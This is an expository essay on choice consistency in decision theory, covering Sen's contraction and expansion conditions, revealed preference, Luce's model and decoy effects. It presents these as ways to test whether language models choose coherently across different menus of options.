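# Menu-dependent and contraction-inconsistent choice as a test of AI coherence

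## Menus, choices and preferences

An agent's behaviour is menu-dependent when its choice between two options changes with what else is on offer. Most economic models rule this out by assuming that a consumer or voter has one fixed ranking of the options and takes the highest-ranked one available. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over whether departures from this assumption are irrational. Researchers now look for them in language models, the AI systems that write text and increasingly make decisions on people's behalf.

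The smallest case of contraction-inconsistent choice needs three options. An agent picks x when offered x and y, but picks y when z is also available. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) gives the example of someone who chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on learning that there is also chocolate mousse.

These choices look incoherent because the diner switched from pie to brownies when mousse was added to the menu, although neither the pie nor the brownies had changed. Switching to the mousse would have seemed unremarkable. No single ranking can produce both choices, since the first requires ranking pie above brownies and the second requires the reverse.

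It is less clear whether contraction-inconsistent choice is incoherent. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that two choices can contradict each other at all. Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, restates his point that picking x from one set and y from a larger one are two actions, not statements that can contradict each other like A and not-A. An observer can find a contradiction only by adding some account of what the agent wanted. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, therefore called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". Sensible people also choose this way. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, retell an old example in which a customer orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also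 on the menu, because they are evidence of a good kitchen.

Brandt and Harrenstein reply that the options in such cases are often described incompletely. A modest guest who avoids the largest slice of cake is choosing between combinations of a slice and what it leaves for everyone else. That seems right, but an observer who is free to redescribe the options without limit can make any behaviour count as consistent.

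### The vocabulary of choice

A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice, such as {pie, brownies}. A *choice function* is a rule that assigns to each menu the option or options the agent chooses from it. A single-valued choice function returns exactly one option, such as pie from {pie, brownies}. A set-valued one returns every option the agent would accept. If it returns {pie, brownies} from the menu {pie, brownies, mousse}, the agent has ruled out the mousse and would be content with either of the others. Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson (2017) note in *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* that some further procedure, such as a coin flip, then determines the final pick.

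A *preference relation* compares options two at a time, as in "pie is at least as good as brownies." If brownies are also at least as good as pie, the agent is indifferent; if not, the agent strictly prefers pie. These comparisons form a ranking if the relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that the relation covers every pair. Transitivity means that if pie is at least as good as brownies, and brownies at least as good as mousse, then pie is at least as good as mousse. Completeness is harder to satisfy in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Her preferences are *incomplete*, which is different from thinking the two losses equally bad.

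A *utility function* represents a ranking by assigning higher numbers to better options, such as 3 to pie, 2 to brownies and 1 to mousse. The numbers 300, 20 and 1 would work equally well, because only their order matters here. For any finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive.

*Revealed preference* infers preferences from choices. If the diner takes pie when brownies are available, the choice reveals that the diner considers pie at least as good as brownies. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on such inferences rather than on psychology. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. A shopper who leaves a large wine shop with one bottle has probably not found the best bottle there. An observer also sees only the item someone took, not all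 the items they would have accepted. Someone who doesn't care whether a screwdriver's handle is red or blue may take red one day and blue the next, and it would be harsh to call that irrational.

Ties make the theory hard to test. If an observer may assume that the agent is indifferent between all the options, any pattern of single picks is consistent with the theory. The x, y, z reversal could then be a tie between x and y that the agent broke differently in each menu. To rule this out, the observer needs to know whether the agent would also have accepted y from the first menu. This is hard to find out with people, who remember the question and get bored, but a language model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of having seen it before.

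### How a language model chooses

The experimenter writes the menu into a prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) includes an example in which option A is a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, option B has 12% and 20%, and the instruction is to reply with A or B only.

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This draw is *sampling*. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

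$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters. Suppose that A scores one point higher than B and that all other tokens are negligible. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the top-scoring answer every time, however slim its lead.

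Users of commercial models find that answers to the same prompt vary even at temperature zero, which in theory should make them repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the load on the server. The number of requests processed together affects the order in which the server adds up rounded numbers, which slightly alters the results. This could change which option a model chooses when two are nearly tied.

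Asking a model the same question many times shows how often it chooses each option. If the model's weights are public, researchers can instead read the probabilities directly, provided that each answer is a single token, which is one reason for labelling options with letters. For closed models, they have to repeat the question in a fresh conversation each time and count the answers, which gets expensive. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, collected 480 replies per decision problem from each open model but only 120 from each commercial one. For a choice near fifty-fifty, the margins of error are roughly 4.5 and 9 percentage points respectively, and a 9-point margin would hide many menu effects.

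*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of its prompt. One requires the model to answer with only the letter A or B, and the other invites it to take its time and reason through the question before answering. In the second version, the probability of the final letter depends on the sampled reasoning before it, so a single reading of the scores no longer gives the overall probability of choosing A.

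Frequencies are also easy to misread. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers had the model Llama-3.3-70B name one destination for departures from a given airport. At temperature 1, 300 calls produced only two different answers. When a model picks one option all or nearly all of the time, a new option could shift the underlying scores considerably without visibly changing the model's choices. An even split, meanwhile, need not mean that the model is choosing at random. In one version of a game that Foster had models play, the payoffs gave no reason to favour either action. Google's Gemma 4 31B, reasoning before it answered, took whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had listed each action first half of the time, the pooled result was exactly fifty-fifty, even though the model was following a fixed rule.

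The sampling protocol can also change the measured effect. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) reports an effect about six points higher with a single answer per prompt at temperature zero than with twenty answers per prompt at temperature 1, on the same model. A comparison of two menus should therefore use the same temperature and number of answers per prompt for both.

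A forced choice between A and B cannot record a tie or a refusal to rank. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore adds two answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide". This is a sensible fix, but it lengthens the list of possible answers, and a strict test of menu dependence would have to treat the longer list as a change in its own right.

### Why coherence matters for AI

A ranking is useful because it describes many choices compactly. Ten options form 1,013 menus with at least two items. An observer who knows an agent's ranking of the options (without ties), and knows that it governs every choice, can predict all 1,013 picks instead of having to watch each one.

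Fitting a single ranking is also a demanding requirement. With three options there are 24 possible single-valued choice functions, and only six of them come from a ranking. Kalai and colleagues relax the requirement by letting different rankings apply to different menus, and ask how many rankings it takes to explain a choice function. For N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choice function, and as N grows almost every choice function needs that many. Allowing that many rankings therefore yields no predictions, whereas observers learn something substantial about a system when its choices fit a single ranking.

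This matters when people delegate decisions to AI. Buchanan and Foster point out that people cannot spell out their preferences for every case a language model will meet, so the model's defaults fill the gaps. If those defaults amount to a ranking, the person delegating can find out what they are and object to them. If they shift with the menu, whoever draws up the menu has some control over the outcome, possibly without knowing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that tests of revealed preference can help work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, by turning vague claims about alignment into claims that data can refute. It also notes that the results so far depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter.

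A ranking also lets an observer ask what a system wants, though philosophers disagree about what the answer would mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the positions. Behaviourists hold that preferences are only summaries of patterns in choice. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, which machines lack even when their behaviour fits a ranking. Functionalists hold that preferences are real, in machines as much as in people, to the extent that the best theories of an agent's behaviour need them. An observer can predict a system's choices without resolving this dispute. Coherence also doesn't establish that a system's aims are good. Kalai and colleagues observe that a ranking could fit all of someone's choices and still run directly against that person's well-being.

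### What pairs cannot test

Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between two items at a time. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave each model every pair from sets of 50 items, in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. Data like these can expose cycles, which no ranking can fit. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

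Choices from pairs can never show the reversal with x, y and z. The reversal breaks *contraction consistency*, which requires an agent that chooses an option from a menu to choose it also from any smaller menu that contains it. The only smaller menus inside {x, y} are {x} and {y}, and an agent facing a single option has nothing to decide, so every set of choices from pairs satisfies the condition. Dean gives the example of a cycle in which an agent chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. These choices meet the condition "trivially", even though no ranking explains them.

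An agent whose pairwise choices are transitive, with x chosen over y, y over z and x over z, might still choose any of the three when offered them together. It might take x, as the ranking x, y, z predicts. It might take y, which is the same reversal as before, or even z, which lost both of its pairs. The pairwise data are identical in all three cases. Utility scores fitted to those data would predict x, but only by assuming that the menu makes no difference, which is the assumption in question.

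Cantone and colleagues work out when a partial record of choices can be extended to every menu without violating contraction consistency. A three-way cycle fails their test because each option loses one of its pairs, so whichever option the agent picks from the full menu, it rejects that option in one of the pairs. If the pairwise choices stay the same, the agent will therefore violate contraction consistency as soon as it chooses from all three. Pairwise choices without a cycle, however, don't show whether the choice from all three will be consistent with them.

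The remedy is to offer larger menus. Dean notes that choices from every menu of two or three options are enough to establish whether a ranking exists. For ten options, that means 165 menus instead of 1,013. For the 50 items that Chawla and colleagues used, it would mean adding 19,600 triples to 1,225 pairs, which may be part of why pairs remain the norm. A smaller experiment could use only a sample of triples. The experimenter removes an option that the model did not choose, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and asks again. This *menu-removal experiment* requires a starting menu of at least three options.

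## Sen's contraction and expansion conditions

Removing an option that the agent did not choose tests contraction consistency, which economists call condition alpha. Alpha governs how choices from a large menu carry over to smaller ones. Two expansion conditions, beta and gamma, govern how choices from small menus carry over to larger ones. The statistician Herman Chernoff stated alpha in 1954, although Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, notes a precursor in the work of John Nash. Cantone and colleagues credit beta and gamma to Sen, who later questioned purely internal consistency.

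Economists check these conditions to learn whether any preference relation could explain the choices, and how orderly that relation would have to be. Theorems establish which conditions to check.

### Alpha and gamma

Write $C(A)$ for the set of options that the agent would accept from menu $A$. Alpha is the condition

$$\text{if } A \subseteq B, \text{ then } C(B) \cap A \subseteq C(A).$$

A diner who chooses brownies from {pie, brownies, mousse} but pie from {pie, brownies} violates the contraction condition. Cantone and colleagues give an equivalent form that is often easier to use: if an agent rejects an option from one menu, it also rejects that option from every larger menu that contains the first.

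The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains alpha as the condition that removing unchosen options does not influence choice. This is accurate for an agent that accepts exactly one option each time, but too strong for an agent that may accept several. Someone could accept only pie from the full menu, then accept either pie or brownies once the mousse is removed. Alpha holds because pie is still acceptable, even though removing a rejected option has changed what the person would accept.

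Gamma concerns the merging of menus:

$$C(A) \cap C(B) \subseteq C(A \cup B).$$

Gamma requires an agent that accepts an option from each of two menus to accept it from the combined menu too. Suppose someone looking for a flat cares about rent and the journey to work, and accepts any flat that comes first on at least one of them. Flat a is the cheapest and the farthest away, flat b is the nearest and the most expensive, and flat c comes second on both counts. The flat-hunter accepts both flats from {a, c}, since c has the shorter journey, and both from {b, c}, since c has the lower rent. From all three, the flat-hunter rejects c because it comes first on neither count, so gamma fails. Alpha holds, because a and b each remain acceptable in every smaller menu they appear in.

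Sen proved in 1971 that choices satisfy both alpha and gamma if and only if there is a binary relation, "at least as good as", that explains them all. This means that for every menu $A$, $C(A)$ consists of the options in $A$ that are at least as good as everything else in $A$. The theorem assumes that the set of options is finite and that the choice from every menu is known.

The proof defines the relation from choices over pairs, so that x is at least as good as y when the agent accepts x from {x, y}. If the agent accepts x from a menu $A$, then by alpha it also accepts x from every pair {x, y} inside $A$, so x is at least as good as everything in $A$. Conversely, if the agent accepts x from all those pairs, then by gamma it accepts x from their union, which is $A$.

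This relation must be complete, because the agent has to accept something from every pair. It cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences, because the agent would then have nothing to accept from the menu of options in the cycle. But it need not be transitive. Brandt and Harrenstein give an example that amounts to an agent who strictly prefers a to c and c to b, yet accepts either one from {a, b}. From all three it accepts only a. These choices satisfy both alpha and gamma, but no ranking produces them, since a ranking would put a strictly above b.

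### Beta and unranked options

Beta rules out such cases. It applies when the agent accepts two options from the same menu:

$$\text{if } A \subseteq B \text{ and } x, y \in C(A), \text{ then } x \in C(B) \text{ exactly when } y \in C(B).$$

In the Encyclopedia's illustration, some friends have no reason to prefer either of two restaurants within walking distance, and then discover that they have a car. They may now reject both restaurants in favor of ones they can drive to, but under beta they cannot reject only one of the two.

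Beta seems less plausible when an agent has two options that it cannot rank. Suppose a job-seeker has an offer x from an orchestra and an offer y from a law firm, and cannot say that either is better or that they are equally good. The orchestra then raises its salary slightly, creating a third offer, x+. She prefers x+ to x, but the rise is too small for her to rank x+ against y, so y remains unranked against both. She will accept any offer as long as the menu contains nothing she prefers to it.

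| Menu | Offers she accepts |
|---|---|
| {x, y} | x and y |
| {x, x+} | x+ |
| {x+, y} | x+ and y |
| {x, x+, y} | x+ and y |

She accepts both x and y from the first menu but only y of the two from the last, so beta fails. Alpha holds because x+ and y, which she accepts from the full menu, are also acceptable in every smaller menu that contains them. Gamma holds because she accepts x+ and y from each pair that contains them and also from the full menu. She accepts x from only one of its two pairs, so gamma doesn't require her to accept it from the full menu.

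Her behaviour is hard to fault, because she never takes an offer when a better one is available and lacks only an opinion on a hard comparison. More generally, according to the Encyclopedia, an agent that accepts every option unless it prefers another available one satisfies alpha and gamma if its strict preferences contain no cycle, but satisfies beta only if its preferences are complete and transitive.

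Alpha and beta together are equivalent to the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a version of which Samuelson introduced in 1938. In words, if the agent accepts x from some menu that contains y, then it never accepts y and rejects x from another menu that contains both. In symbols,

$$\text{if } A \subseteq B \text{ and } C(B) \cap A \neq \emptyset, \text{ then } C(A) = C(B) \cap A.$$

Under the weak axiom, when a menu shrinks and at least one previously accepted option remains, the agent accepts exactly the previously accepted options that remain. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that, if the set of options is finite and the observer has seen every menu, the weak axiom holds exactly when a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, explains all the choices.

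Transitivity is the new part, and three options are enough to derive it. Suppose the agent accepts x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. It must accept at least one option from {x, y, z}. If it accepts z, then by alpha it also accepts z from {y, z}. Since it accepts y from {y, z} too, beta implies that it accepts y from {x, y, z}. If it accepts y from {x, y, z}, the same reasoning applied to {x, y} shows that it also accepts x. So it accepts x from {x, y, z} in every case, and by alpha it accepts x from {x, z}.

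The job-seeker's choice from the full menu also suggests that she never thought x and y equally good, which her choice from {x, y} alone could not show. If they had been tied, the rise would have made her prefer x+ to y, and she would have accepted only x+. Instead, she still accepts y. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, build a theory of choice on a relaxed version of the weak axiom, and argue that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness in this way. However, the choices in the table could also come from someone who can tell x from x+ side by side but cannot tell either of them from y in value, and who would sincerely report ties.

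### An agent that accepts one option

Most experiments record a single pick from each menu. If the agent really accepts only one option each time, beta holds trivially, because it applies only when the agent accepts two options from the same menu. Alpha alone then guarantees a ranking.

To prove this, we offer the agent the full set and put its choice at the top of a list. We then remove that option, offer the rest, and write the new choice second, continuing until no options remain. For any menu $A$, let $x$ be the member of $A$ highest on the list. The agent chose $x$ from a set containing $x$ and everything below it on the list, which includes all of $A$. By alpha, it must also accept $x$ from $A$. Since it accepts only one option from each menu, it always chooses the one highest on the list.

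For ten options, this procedure needs only nine choices, but it produces a list from any agent, even one that chooses at random. The list is a ranking if and only if the agent's choices satisfy alpha, and testing alpha fully means checking the other 1,004 menus.

The conditions differ in strength when choice is single-valued. Of the 24 such choice functions on three options, all satisfy beta, 12 satisfy gamma, and only 6 satisfy alpha. The six that satisfy alpha are the ones that come from rankings. These also satisfy gamma, as do six more whose pairwise choices form a cycle, so that no option wins two pairs and gamma never applies.

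Unranked options, like ties, can mislead an observer who sees only single picks. If the job-seeker takes x from {x, y} and y from {x, x+, y}, her picks violate alpha, even though the full sets of offers she finds acceptable satisfy it.

One remedy is to let people choose several options at once. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of two, three or four gift-card bundles, drawn from a set of six, and let them select as many as they liked from each menu. At the end, each person took a single bundle from one of those menus, chosen at random. People lost part of a cash payment if they took a bundle outside their original selection, and they received a random bundle if they had selected the whole menu. They therefore had a reason to select everything they liked best and nothing worse.

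Participants could choose more than one item, and from menus of four they selected a single item only 28.5% of the time. On average, Gerasimou had to discard about 11 of a person's 50 choices before one ranking, with ties allowed, could explain the rest. For all 10,000 simulated random choosers, the number was at least 25. For 100 of the participants it was 15 or fewer, and 83% of these had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking. Requiring a single choice from each menu would have hidden those ties. The analysis assumes that people can rank every pair of bundles, so it may have counted some people as indifferent between two bundles that they could not compare.

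### Choosing in rounds

A hiring committee with a hundred applications might split them into two piles, draw up a shortlist from each, and then choose from the combined shortlist. *Path independence*, which the economist Charles Plott studied in 1973, requires this to give the same result as a single choice from the whole set:

$$C(A \cup B) = C\big(C(A) \cup C(B)\big).$$

Brandt and Harrenstein report a 1981 theorem by Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski that splits path independence into alpha and a second condition, often called the Aizerman condition, under which removing rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable. Together, the two conditions guarantee that an agent accepts exactly the same options after any rejected ones are removed. The Encyclopedia's explanation of alpha describes this combined guarantee.

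An agent that strictly prefers a to c and c to b, but accepts either of a and b, fails this test. If it compares a with c first, it rejects c, then compares a with b and accepts both. If it chose from all three at once, it would accept only a, because the presence of c would rule out b. Whoever arranges the rounds can therefore get b accepted by eliminating c in an earlier round.

Nobody can change what the job-seeker accepts by reordering the rounds. Her preferences are incomplete, but her strict preferences are transitive, so if a round removes an offer that would have beaten x, the better offer that eliminated it also beats x. The flat-hunter's choices are path independent too, despite failing gamma, because the cheapest flat overall is also the cheapest in its own pile. Path independence therefore doesn't require gamma, and the agent with a, b and c shows that alpha and gamma together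 don't guarantee path independence.

### Giving up contraction consistency

Researchers who study voting have a separate reason to want to drop alpha. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, describe it as the main cause of results such as Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limit how a group can combine its members' rankings into one. Gamma contributes much less to these results. If a group or a person satisfies gamma but not alpha, their choices can still be rationalised in a weaker sense.

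Suppose that each menu has its own preference relation, complete and without cycles of strict preference, and that the agent accepts every option that has no strictly preferred alternative in that menu. These relations could fit any behaviour without a further restriction, so suppose also that if the agent strictly prefers x to y in some menu, it still does so when other options are removed. Adding options, however, may eliminate a strict preference. Brandt and Dong call choices that fit such a family of relations *locally rationalisable*.

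Tyson explains the restriction in terms of perception. A shopper who sees that camera x is better than camera y when comparing only those two may miss the difference on a crowded shelf. In Brandt and Dong's example, the agent accepts only x from {x, y}, only x from {x, z} and only y from {y, z}, but accepts both x and y from {x, y, z}. This violates alpha, since y is acceptable in the full menu but not in {x, y}. The pattern is locally rationalisable because adding z to {x, y} only removes the strict preference for x over y.

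Local rationalisability is equivalent to gamma. Tyson proved this, and John Duggan proved it again in 2019, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. To see that local rationalisability implies gamma, suppose the choices are locally rationalisable and the agent accepts y from both $A$ and $B$. Any option it strictly preferred to y in the combined menu would belong to $A$ or $B$. The preference would persist in that menu, so the agent would have rejected y there. So no such option exists, and the agent accepts y from the combined menu.

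For the other direction, assume gamma. Say that the agent strictly prefers x to y in menu $A$ if it rejects y from every menu inside $A$ that contains them both. If the agent strictly prefers nothing in $A$ to y in this sense, then for each x in $A$ there is a menu inside $A$ that contains x and y and from which the agent accepts y. The union of these menus is $A$, so by gamma the agent accepts y from $A$.

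This excuses an agent that accepts too many options from a large menu, but not a diner who chooses pie over brownies and pie over mousse, then switches to brownies when all three are available. To reject pie from the full menu, the diner must strictly prefer another dessert to it there. That preference would have to persist when only those two desserts are offered, but the diner chose pie in both pairs.

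Tyson's account also assumes that adding options never makes a choice simpler, but sometimes it does. Tyson mentions a case suggested by Yossi Feinberg, in which a choice between a firing squad and the electric chair becomes much easier when dinner with the Queen at Buckingham Palace is added to the menu. This case is a problem for the account only if adding the dinner somehow brings out a preference between the two executions that was not there before.

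The essay *Rational choice* holds that rationality requires gamma but not alpha or beta. It argues that an agent can violate either alpha or beta without ever being led through a series of decisions to an outcome it would have refused at the start.

### When some menus are missing

All these theorems assume that the observer has seen the choice from every menu. Tyson quotes the philosopher Hans Herzberger's warning about "gerrymandered satisfaction" of the conditions, in which choices pass only because the menus on which they would fail are missing. The simplest case is a three-way cycle recorded only from pairs. Recording larger menus helps but may not be enough. Cantone and colleagues construct a record over four options that includes all four menus of three and satisfies alpha, yet any choice from the full set of four would violate alpha. Each option is rejected from some menu in the record,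 so alpha requires the agent to reject it from the full set too, which leaves nothing to choose.

Cantone and colleagues prove that any partial record of choices that satisfies beta can be extended to a complete record that also satisfies beta. Extension can fail under alpha, because alpha can rule out every option in a menu not yet offered.

The proof for alpha and gamma defines the relation from choices on pairs, then merges the pairs step by step, so it uses every pair and the intermediate menus. The proof for alpha and beta derives transitivity from menus of three, which is why Dean requires all the pairs and triples.

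When the record is less complete than that, Dean recommends a different test, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. An option x is revealed preferred to y if the agent accepts x from a menu containing y, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. Under the axiom, if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never accepts y and rejects x from a menu containing both. The test works on any collection of menus, and the observed choices pass exactly when a complete and transitive ranking fits them. If the agent picks one option from each menu and there are no ties, the axiom requires only that the revealed preferences contain no cycle. An experimenter who offers a language model only a sample of triples should use this test rather than check alpha and beta separately. But a pass is weak evidence of coherence if the sampled menus barely overlap, because choices from menus with no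 options in common can't contradict each other.

Some menus never arise because of what is being chosen. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) consider 100 delegates who must divide a budget. Majorities prefer proposal A to B, B to C and C to A. If these were the only options, each would lose to another, and a committee that followed the majority could accept none of them. If the committee may also adopt any mixture of the proposals, Brandl and Brandt's rule selects one part A, one part B and four parts C, and the resulting choices satisfy both contraction and expansion consistency. The majority cycle doesn't make the choices inconsistent because the committee never has to choose from the three proposals alone. Agents that choose from short lists of separate options, as language models usually do in experiments, can't avoid the problem this way.

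Applying the theorems about alpha with gamma, and alpha with beta, also requires knowing every option the agent would accept, but an experimenter normally sees one pick at a time. Dean finds it unsatisfactory to repeat the question and count an option as accepted if the agent ever picks it, and suggests modelling the distribution of choices instead. If a language model answered the same question 400 times, the repeat-and-count method would treat an option picked once and an option picked 399 times as equally acceptable.

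## Consistency when choices are random

To model the distribution of an agent's choices, economists replace the choice function with *choice probabilities*. Here $p(x, S)$ is the probability that the agent picks option $x$ from menu $S$, and the probabilities for each menu add up to one.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, distinguish two kinds of random choice data. One pools the choices of people with different tastes. The other comes from one person who answers the same question differently on different occasions, perhaps by mistake or because they like to randomise. The conditions below apply to both, but some are much stricter than others.

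### Luce's model

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the most demanding of the standard models in 1959. Each option has a fixed positive weight $w(x)$, and the agent picks it with probability

$$p(x, S) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)}.$$

If pie has weight 3 and brownies have weight 1, the diner takes pie 75% of the time. A mousse with weight 1 lowers this to 60%, leaving 20% each for the brownies and the mousse. Pie is still three times as likely as brownies. This is Luce's *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which requires that for any two menus $A$ and $B$ containing both x and y,

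$$\frac{p(x, A)}{p(y, A)} = \frac{p(x, B)}{p(y, B)}$$

whenever the probabilities are positive. As Strzalecki (2023), in *Stochastic Choice*, notes, if every option on every menu has a positive probability, IIA holds exactly when Luce's model does. The formula clearly implies IIA. For the converse, take each option's probability in the full set as its weight. IIA then fixes the ratios in every smaller menu, and because the probabilities add up to one, the ratios fix the probabilities.

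If $v(x) = \log w(x)$, the log-odds of choosing x over y are $v(x) - v(y)$ in every menu that contains both. The log-odds of choosing pie over brownies are log 3, or 1.10 nats, with or without the mousse. An experimenter can therefore measure a violation of IIA as a shift in log-odds between menus.

Written in terms of $v$, Luce's formula is the same function that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities. But language models need not satisfy IIA, because the scores depend on the whole prompt, including the list of options. Luce's model restricts choice probabilities only because it holds each option's score fixed across menus. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a *universal logit* model in which the scores may vary with the menu. This model can reproduce any positive choice probabilities, since each score can be the logarithm of the option's probability.

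Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name is about voting. It requires a group's ranking of x against y to depend only on how the members rank x against y. The menu stays the same while the members' opinions of the other options vary.

Some economists also use the name IIA for alpha, which is yet another condition. The diner who switches from pie to brownies when mousse is added to the menu violates alpha. But if the diner always chooses this way, the choices satisfy Luce's IIA by default. Pie and brownies never both have a positive probability of being chosen from the same menu, so there are no ratios to compare.

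### Random utility and regularity

In a *random utility model*, the agent draws a ranking from a fixed probability distribution before each choice and takes the highest-ranked available option. So $p(x, S)$ is the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else in S. The distribution must not depend on the menu, since otherwise the model could fit any behaviour.

Another version of Luce's model gives each option a fixed utility plus a random shock. Strzalecki notes that the two versions are equivalent if the shocks are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution.

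Every random utility model satisfies *regularity*, under which adding options never makes an existing option more likely:

$$\text{if } x \in A \subseteq B, \text{ then } p(x, A) \geq p(x, B).$$

This is because a ranking that puts x first in the larger menu also puts it first in the smaller one. If every probability is 0 or 1, regularity is the same condition as alpha.

These conditions are easy to satisfy. An agent that picks uniformly at random from every menu fits Luce's model with equal weights, and so satisfies IIA and regularity. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) argues that some random utility models are far from rational, and that anyone who uses one to describe a rational agent should consider requiring the model's utility functions to be consistent with one another.

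### The second bus

Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| Luce's model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Elimination by aspects | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Luce's model gives the blue bus the same weight as the red one, so it predicts that adding the blue bus makes the commuter drive less often, even though the buses differ only in color. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, using recordings of classical music instead of buses.

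Amos Tversky's *elimination by aspects* (1972) gives a more plausible answer. The agent picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Half the time, our commuter first looks for privacy, and only the car is left. Otherwise the commuter first looks for a journey without parking, both buses remain, and a coin toss decides between them.

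Adding the second bus raises the odds of the car against the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, a shift of 0.69 nats, so elimination by aspects violates IIA. It still satisfies regularity, because the car stays at 50% and the red bus falls to 25%. A random utility model also fits these choices if it gives probability 1/4 to each of the four rankings that put the car first or last, with the buses in either order. A violation of IIA therefore refutes Luce's model but not random utility. If an experimenter adds a paraphrase of an option to a language model's menu, even a sensible model would probably violate IIA.

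Averaging over different agents, or over different wordings of a prompt, can also break IIA, since an average of Luce models is usually not a Luce model. But averaging preserves regularity if the weight on each agent or wording does not change with the menu. If adding z to the menu does not raise the probability of choosing x for any agent or wording, it cannot raise the average probability either.

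*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two agents in which the average probability of choosing x rises from 0.45 to 0.55 when z joins x and y. Both agents violate regularity even before averaging, since x rises from 0.2 to 0.3 for one and from 0.7 to 0.8 for the other. Averaging does create a reversal that neither agent shows alone, in which y is more popular than x in the pair but less popular than x among all three.

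### Decoys and other context effects

Suppose that customers split evenly between cameras x and y. The shop then adds z, which is the same as x but costs more, and now 60% of customers choose x, 38% choose y and 2% choose z. No random utility model can produce this. The rankings that put x first among the three would need a total probability of 0.6, and all of them put x above y, so customers offered only x and y would have to choose x at least 60% of the time, not 50%.

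A ten-point rise can be hard to tell from chance. Foster collected 120 replies per menu from commercial models, and with that many replies, a ten-point rise is about one and a half standard errors.

Psychologists call the camera pattern the *attraction effect*. Im (2024), in lecture slides on Strzalecki's book *Stochastic Choice Theory*, reports that adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points in the classic 1982 study by Joel Huber and colleagues. The study used hypothetical choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets. Im also reports a gain of 17.5 points in Itamar Simonson's 1989 study of the *compromise effect*, in which an option gains share when a new, more extreme option makes it the middle one. In the *similarity effect*, a new option draws choices mainly from the existing option it resembles, as the blue bus does from the red.

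The similarity effect breaks IIA but not necessarily regularity. The other two break regularity only if the favoured option's gain outweighs whatever the new option takes for itself. Suppose z joins x and y, and the odds of x against y grow by a factor $k$. Then x becomes more likely exactly when

$$k > 1 + \frac{p(z, \{x,y,z\})}{p(y, \{x,y,z\})}.$$

For the cameras, $k$ is 1.58 and the right-hand side is only 1.05, because so few people buy the decoy. Extreme options are more popular than dominated decoys. In the experiment in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, people chose extreme options in 27% of the relevant trials and dominated decoys in 2%. If x and y started at 50% each, and adding an extreme option z changed the shares of x, y and z to 45%, 28% and 27%, the odds of x against y would have grown by a factor of 1.61, but the right-hand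 side would be 1.96. The probability of choosing x would have fallen from 50% to 45%, in line with regularity. But counting only the people who chose x or y would show x's share rising from 50% to 62%.

*Swipe now, regret later?* reports that, among people paying cash, adding a third option raised the middle option's market share from 48% to 64% for a thermos bottle and from 45% to 71% for chocolates. Among people paying by credit card, the share did not rise for either product. The cash results violate regularity only if the shares were calculated from all buyers, including those who chose the third option.

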